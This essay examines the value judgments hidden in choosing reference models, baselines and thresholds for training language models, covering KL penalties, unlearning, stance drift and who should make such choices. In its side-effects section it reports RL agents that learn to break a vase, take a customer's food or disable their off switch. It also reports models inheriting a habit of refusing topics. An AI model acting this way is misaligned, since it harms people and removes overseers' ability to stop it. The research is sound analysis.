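Choosing a reference can be a value judgment even if nobody weighed values at the time. Li and colleagues used encyclopedia text as their retain set because unlearning worked better with it, and their model lost knowledge of introductory virology. A student who wanted help with virology could ask why that loss was acceptable. "The method worked better" is a good answer only if removing the hazardous knowledge mattered more than keeping the harmless knowledge.

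Most aims allow several possible references. A developer who wants a KL penalty to prevent bizarre text could use a pretrained model, an SFT model or a checkpoint from an earlier round of reinforcement learning. But when someone asks a company to delete their data, the natural reference is a model trained without it, so the developer has little choice. The value judgment was made earlier, when someone decided that people may demand deletion.

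A developer who has chosen a reference distribution still has to decide what is normal within it. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026) points out that the mean, median and mode of a model's possible outputs can be far apart, so anyone describing its norm has to choose one. Suppose a model answers a question in 10 words 45% of the time, in 60 words 30% of the time and in 800 words 25% of the time. The mode is 10 words, the median is 60 and the mean is about 220, and a developer could defend any of them as the normal length.

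### Common and proper

"Normal" can mean common or proper. A reference model's probabilities measure only how common a response is in that model's output. A developer who penalizes the model being trained for departing from those probabilities treats common responses as worth keeping, which is a judgment about what is proper.

People easily mix two senses of "normal", the average and the ideal. Bear and Knobe (2017), in *Normality*, asked 92 people about 20 everyday quantities. Some participants estimated the average amount, some gave the ideal amount and the rest said what was normal. For daily television, the average estimate was 4.0 hours, the ideal was 2.3 and the normal amount was 3.0. The normal amount fell between the average and the ideal in 14 of the 20 cases, about twice as many as chance would predict. One exception was how late doctors run. Participants put the average delay at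 18 minutes and the ideal at 4, but the normal delay at slightly over 18.

In a later experiment, Bear and Knobe showed people 100 pictures of an invented hunting tool, each with a grade for how well it hunted. They varied the typical length and the best length separately. When participants adjusted a picture to show a normal tool, both lengths influenced the result. Participants asked to show an average tool were not drawn toward the best length, so the first group had not simply misremembered the average. Ideals had much less influence when people judged whether everyday amounts were large or small, so the size of the effect depends on the question.

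None of these participants judged language models, but people could easily make the same move from what is typical to what is right when judging them. For example, the lower limit of the "normal range" for the Assistant persona is a percentile of positions recorded in English. We cannot infer from it whether a model should stay above that limit when writing a ghost story or answering in Swahili.

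A model's own output may also mix what is common with what is considered ideal. *A Theory of Response Sampling in LLMs* (2024) studied three settings and found that models' samples shifted from what was statistically likely toward an ideal under some value system. If so, a developer who uses a model as a neutral record of common behaviour may also be adopting somebody's ideals.

### How fine-tuning data changes a model's stances

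Experiments can test only the premise that the candidates lead to importantly different behaviour. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked models' opinions through SFT and preference training, using 550 questions adapted from prompts by people in 75 countries. There were 50 questions on each of 11 topics, such as abortion, immigration and the death penalty. Each model answered every question five times, and GPT-4o rated each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed. Two of the researchers checked 100 of these ratings and agreed with 92%.

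Researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on one of two public datasets. WildChat contains real conversations between people and GPT-3.5, and Alpaca contains instructions and answers that an older OpenAI model wrote. Developers use both datasets to teach models to follow instructions, not to give the models opinions.

The two datasets nevertheless produced different opinions. When the 3-billion-parameter Llama model was trained on WildChat, its share of neutral answers on immigration rose by 38 percentage points, nearly all of it in the first tenth of training. When it was trained on Alpaca, the neutral share rose by only 1 point, while the share of answers supporting immigration rose by 15. The models had adopted the most common stance in their training data. Among examples related to the test questions, 72% were neutral in WildChat and 67% were supportive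 in Alpaca.

Neutrality is also a stance that people can object to. Bhatia and colleagues examined 500 of the neutral WildChat examples and found that 62% were refusals and 38% were balanced answers. A developer who chose WildChat would therefore transfer GPT-3.5's tendency to decline such subjects to their own model, which some users would welcome and others would find evasive.

The SFT model is the usual reference for preference training, so these results support the premise. But preference training also starts from the SFT model, so the results do not show how much of the opinions expressed in a final model's outputs comes from the reference.

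### What preference training left unchanged

Bhatia and colleagues then trained the SFT models on two standard preference datasets and concluded that stances changed little. This might seem to show that the reference model holds opinions in place. SimPO, which has no reference model, provides a check. The table shows the change in the share of supportive answers after training on UltraFeedback, in percentage points:

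| Topic | PPO, with a KL penalty | DPO | SimPO, no reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +5 | +7 | +11 |
| Immigration | +11 | +2 | +18 |
| Action on climate change | +20 | +1 | +27 |

On abortion, SimPO moved the model only slightly more than the other two methods, so a model can keep its opinions without a reference. On immigration and climate change, SimPO raised support much more than DPO, although its learning rate was one-twentieth of DPO's. We would expect this if the reference were restraining DPO, but PPO also has a reference, and it raised support for climate action by 20 points. Shifts of 20 and 27 points are also hard to call small.

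Another possible explanation is the preference data. Bhatia and colleagues found that the preferred and rejected answers in both datasets usually took nearly the same stance and differed mainly in style, such as tone or length. When both answers take the same stance, training a model to prefer one doesn't teach it to change its stance.

To test this, they built a dataset in which the answers differed sharply in values. Another model wrote two answers to each of 9,453 prompts, one supporting a position and one opposing it. In half of the runs the supportive answers were the preferred ones, and in the other half the opposing answers were. These are the results on immigration for the small Llama model that had been through SFT on WildChat:

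| Method | Rise in support when supportive answers were preferred | Rise in opposition when opposing answers were preferred |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0 points | 8 points |
| DPO | 53 points | 46 points |
| SimPO | 15 points | 2 points |

On abortion, DPO raised support by 84 points in one condition and opposition by 90 points in the other. So preference training can overturn the stances a model learned in SFT. Much of the earlier stability is explained by the lack of contrast in ordinary preference data.

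It is less clear how much the reference contributes. Bhatia and colleagues attribute PPO's small changes to its KL penalty, and a weaker penalty did allow larger shifts. But SimPO, which uses no reference, also produced much smaller changes than DPO in their experiments. They attribute this to SimPO's fixed target margin, though its lower learning rate could be the reason.

PPO was also far less steady when training began from the Alpaca model. Under PPO, opposition to immigration rose by 37 points when the preferred answers opposed it, compared with 26 under DPO. The paper reports identical changes for Llama and Qwen in this condition, so at least one set must be a mistake. Either way, a KL penalty did not reliably preserve the original stance.

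The missing experiment would start all runs from the WildChat model but use the Alpaca model as the reference in half of them. Any difference in the final stances would be due to the reference.

### One vase, three baselines

Researchers who study side effects ran into a similar problem before language models became the focus of alignment work. They wanted an agent to do its task without disrupting its surroundings, so they subtracted a penalty from its reward:

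reward − β · deviation from a baseline state

In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) compared three baselines. The starting-state baseline is the world as it was when the agent began. The inaction baseline is the world as it would be now if the agent had never done anything. The stepwise inaction baseline is the world as it would be if the agent had skipped only its latest action.

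In one of their examples, a vase is moving along a conveyor belt and will break at the end. The agent earns 50 points for taking it off. Should it then leave the vase alone or put it back on the belt?

Krakovna and colleagues measure deviation by which states the agent can still reach, but a simpler measure is enough to show the problem. Suppose the task lasts 20 steps and a vase left on the belt is broken from step 5 onward. With the first two baselines, the agent loses 10 points for every step in which the vase's condition, intact or broken, differs from the baseline. With the stepwise baseline, it loses 10 points once for each action that changes whether the vase will eventually break. The agent's total is then:

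| Baseline | Takes the vase off and leaves it | Takes it off, then puts it back to break |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | 50 | −110 |
| Inaction | −110 | 50 |
| Stepwise inaction | 40 | 30 |

Under the inaction baseline, the agent does best to rescue the vase, collect the reward and then destroy the vase, because it would have broken if the agent had done nothing. Under the other two baselines, the agent does best to leave the rescued vase intact.

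Both of those baselines fail in other cases. In another example, the belt carries a dish of sushi toward a hungry customer. The dish is uneaten in the starting state, so an agent that uses the starting state as its baseline has an incentive to take the customer's food away. In the experiments, the agent did so under two of the three measures of deviation.

*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) discusses a case in which the stepwise baseline fails. An agent leaves the house to go shopping, and if the front door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase. The agent is penalized for the future damage when it opens the door. The penalty is the same whether or not the agent closes the door behind it, so it has no incentive to prevent the damage.

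Two of these baselines are less neutral than the word "inaction" suggests. Lindner and colleagues note that an agent that does nothing while driving on a highway will probably crash. Krakovna and colleagues add that if doing nothing on a winding road always leads to a crash, the agent is not penalized for spilling coffee in the car, since the crash would have spilled it anyway.

Using a different measure of deviation can fix some of these failures but sometimes causes others. If the penalty applies only to losing options permanently, the agent incurs no penalty for taking the vase off the belt and has no reason to put it back. But in a separate test with the inaction baseline, measures that penalized only losses led the agent to disable its off switch. Lindner and colleagues conclude that designers still have to specify which effects are good or bad, a task the penalty was partly meant to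 spare them.

The three baselines have rough counterparts among the references for language models. A frozen original model resembles the starting state. A model retrained without the forget set resembles the inaction baseline, since it represents what would have happened without that data. A reference that developers reset during training resembles the stepwise baseline and has a similar weakness, because a policy is not penalized further for an exploit it learned before the last reset, just as the agent is not penalized further for leaving the door open.

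### Thresholds and the cost of mistakes

Some references come with a threshold, and philosophers of science have argued that setting a threshold requires a value judgment. In 1953, Richard Rudner argued that scientists make value judgments whenever they accept a hypothesis, because evidence never makes it certain and they must decide how much evidence is enough, which depends on how bad a mistake would be. In his example, people should demand stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers now use the term "inductive risk" for the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis.

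A safety filter faces the same problem with every document. Let p be the probability that a document is hazardous, M the cost of keeping a hazardous document and F the cost of removing a harmless one. Removing the document is the better choice when

p · M > (1 − p) · F

which means when p is above F / (F + M). If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. If keeping a hazardous document is 9 times as bad, it is 0.1, and if it is 99 times as bad, it is 0.01. No measurement of the classifier's accuracy can supply this ratio.

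Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists need not accept hypotheses and can instead report probabilities, leaving the decisions to others. A classifier can output probabilities too, but the developer who uses it still has to put each document in the training data or leave it out. Sampling documents according to their scores, as GPT-3's developers did, avoids a sharp cut-off, but someone still has to decide how quickly the chance of inclusion should fall as the score drops.

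In 2000, Heather Douglas extended Rudner's argument to earlier stages of research. In her main case, pathologists disagreed about which slides of rat liver showed tumours after exposure to dioxin, so the risk of error was already present when they labelled the slides. Developers face the same risk when they label examples for a filter. Some papers will look hazardous to one biologist and routine to another, and the developer's decisions about them will affect what the classifier removes. Somebody also has to decide which borderline passages the model should keep when building a retain set for unlearning, and this carries the same risk.

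Inductive risk has limits as an argument about references. It concerns the consequences of errors, so it applies most directly to factual questions, such as whether a document would help someone build a weapon. It is less useful for deciding whether a model should support immigration. The choice of threshold also matters less when the classifier is better, because there are fewer false positives and false negatives.

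### Objections

Technical constraints shorten the list of candidate references, since the reference model has to fit in memory and the retain set has to exist, but they seldom reduce it to one. Engineers might still call the choice purely technical, and they would be right if the remaining candidates all led to the same behaviour in every respect that people care about. Wu and Echarghaoui's finding that the choice of a single DPO reference mattered little might be such a case. But they measured only accuracy on preference pairs, and models with equal accuracy could still differ in the opinions they express.

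Another reply is that developers can use whichever reference performs best. That can settle the matter where people agree on the test, as they do about whether the answer to an arithmetic problem is correct. But Bhatia and colleagues' fine-tuning considerably changed the models' stances without lowering their scores on four standard benchmarks, so a developer who checked only those benchmarks would have had no warning. Broader tests would help, though someone has to choose them and decide how much each one counts. When Ai2 changed the tasks it used to choose Olmo 3's data, the best mix of topics changed too.

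Methods without a reference escape the argument as stated, since its first premise is false of them. But they still have a starting checkpoint, and SimPO left the model's stance on abortion close to where SFT had put it. A similar argument therefore applies to the choice of SFT data. A method whose formula has no reference may also still use one implicitly. For example, the penalty that Xiao and colleagues designed to avoid a reference model amounts to using a uniform one. Still, reference-free methods leave developers with one fewer influence to check.

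The most persuasive objection is that some references are better than others by any reasonable standard. For example, a model that writes coherent answers is a better reference than one that repeats a single word. More generally, if one candidate is at least as good as another in every respect anyone cares about, and better in some, preferring it is still a value judgment, but one that nobody has reason to dispute.

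One example is the choice between a pretrained and a fine-tuned reference. In *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, Lake, Choi and Durrett (2025) re-examined reports that alignment makes models less varied. They found that aligned models mostly drop irrelevant and unhelpful content, and give longer answers that combine what a base model would spread over several responses. They found little evidence that alignment removes useful information. This suggests that the fine-tuned model is simply better.

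Sorensen (2025) found in *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models* that pretrained models were better at matching the spread of human answers and at adapting to different people's judgments, but worse at following instructions.

Both findings can be correct. Suppose a pretrained model recommends tea in 70% of its answers and coffee in 30%, while a fine-tuned model mentions both drinks every time. Someone choosing a drink loses nothing by using the fine-tuned model, but a researcher using it to predict a survey loses the 70/30 split. The better reference therefore depends on whose needs come first.

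Such conflicts may shrink as methods improve. Sorensen's own training method, Spectrum Tuning, improved both instruction-following and several kinds of pluralism. If one model is eventually best at both, developers will not have to choose between instruction-following and pluralism.

### Who should choose

If some of these choices depend on values, it matters who makes them. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, asks a related question about the people who compare a model's responses during preference training. Coyne distinguishes three roles for them:

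- **Extension.** Annotators apply the developers' own preferences to cases that the developers have no time to judge. The developers can overrule them at will.
- **Evidence.** Annotators help the developers find something out, either about the world or about what a community thinks. Ignoring them would be irrational.
- **Authority.** Annotators have a right to decide because they represent the public. The developers should follow their decision even if they disagree with it.

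The role annotators play affects how a developer should recruit and check them. InstructGPT is Coyne's main example of extension. OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they generally turned away applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. This screening makes sense if annotators stand in for the researchers, but it would be self-defeating if they were supposed to represent the public, because it would exclude people who disagree with the researchers.

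Coyne does not discuss reference distributions, but the three roles can be applied to the people who choose or write them. The table is one way of doing so:

| Decision | Most suitable role | Who would decide | How to check the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tone of the SFT examples | Extension | The developer | Compare with examples the developer wrote |
| Which virology a retain set should protect | Evidence about facts | Virologists and biosecurity specialists | Test the unlearned model on new questions |
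| Whether text in a dialect is offensive or ordinary | Evidence about a community | Speakers of the dialect | Check that the speakers are typical of the community, without requiring them to agree |
| Whether the model should take sides on immigration | Authority | A randomly chosen, representative panel | Check how the panel was chosen and whether the developer followed its decision |

The first row follows Coyne's view that companies have a legitimate interest in how their products speak. For the last row, Coyne thinks developers should seek binding input from the public, because reasonable people disagree and the decision affects them all. The second row combines two questions. Virologists can say which knowledge is hazardous, but their expertise doesn't settle how much useful knowledge to give up for safety. A panel with authority might have to decide that.

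A panel would have to judge reference models by comparing how models behave after training against each one, perhaps with a set of questions like Bhatia and colleagues', because it could not judge a reference model by reading its probabilities. Training could also fail to carry out the panel's decision, since a KL penalty can pass on the reference model's preferences even when the reward model captures the panel's preferences perfectly. A developer who promises to follow a panel would therefore have to check that the final model follows the panel's decision.

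Coyne also warns that these roles can obscure responsibility. A company might call its annotators independent while controlling who they are and which of their judgments count. If the model then causes harm, the company appears less responsible than it is. A company could do the same with a reference by describing its corpus as reflecting the community's standards when its own staff chose the sources and set the cut-off. Calling the reference a software default shifts the blame further, to people who never saw the product.

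Coyne mainly recommends dividing annotation by subject, with separate processes for style, facts, offensiveness and politics. Developers can do this with retain sets and reference corpora by assembling them from parts that different people have chosen. A single reference model is harder to divide because it sets the tone, facts and political stance together. A developer who adopts an SFT model for its clear prose also adopts its slant on immigration. Developers can combine several models, as DeepSeek did for V4, but someone still has to decide how much weight each one gets. Coyne leaves open who should decide when the separate processes conflict.
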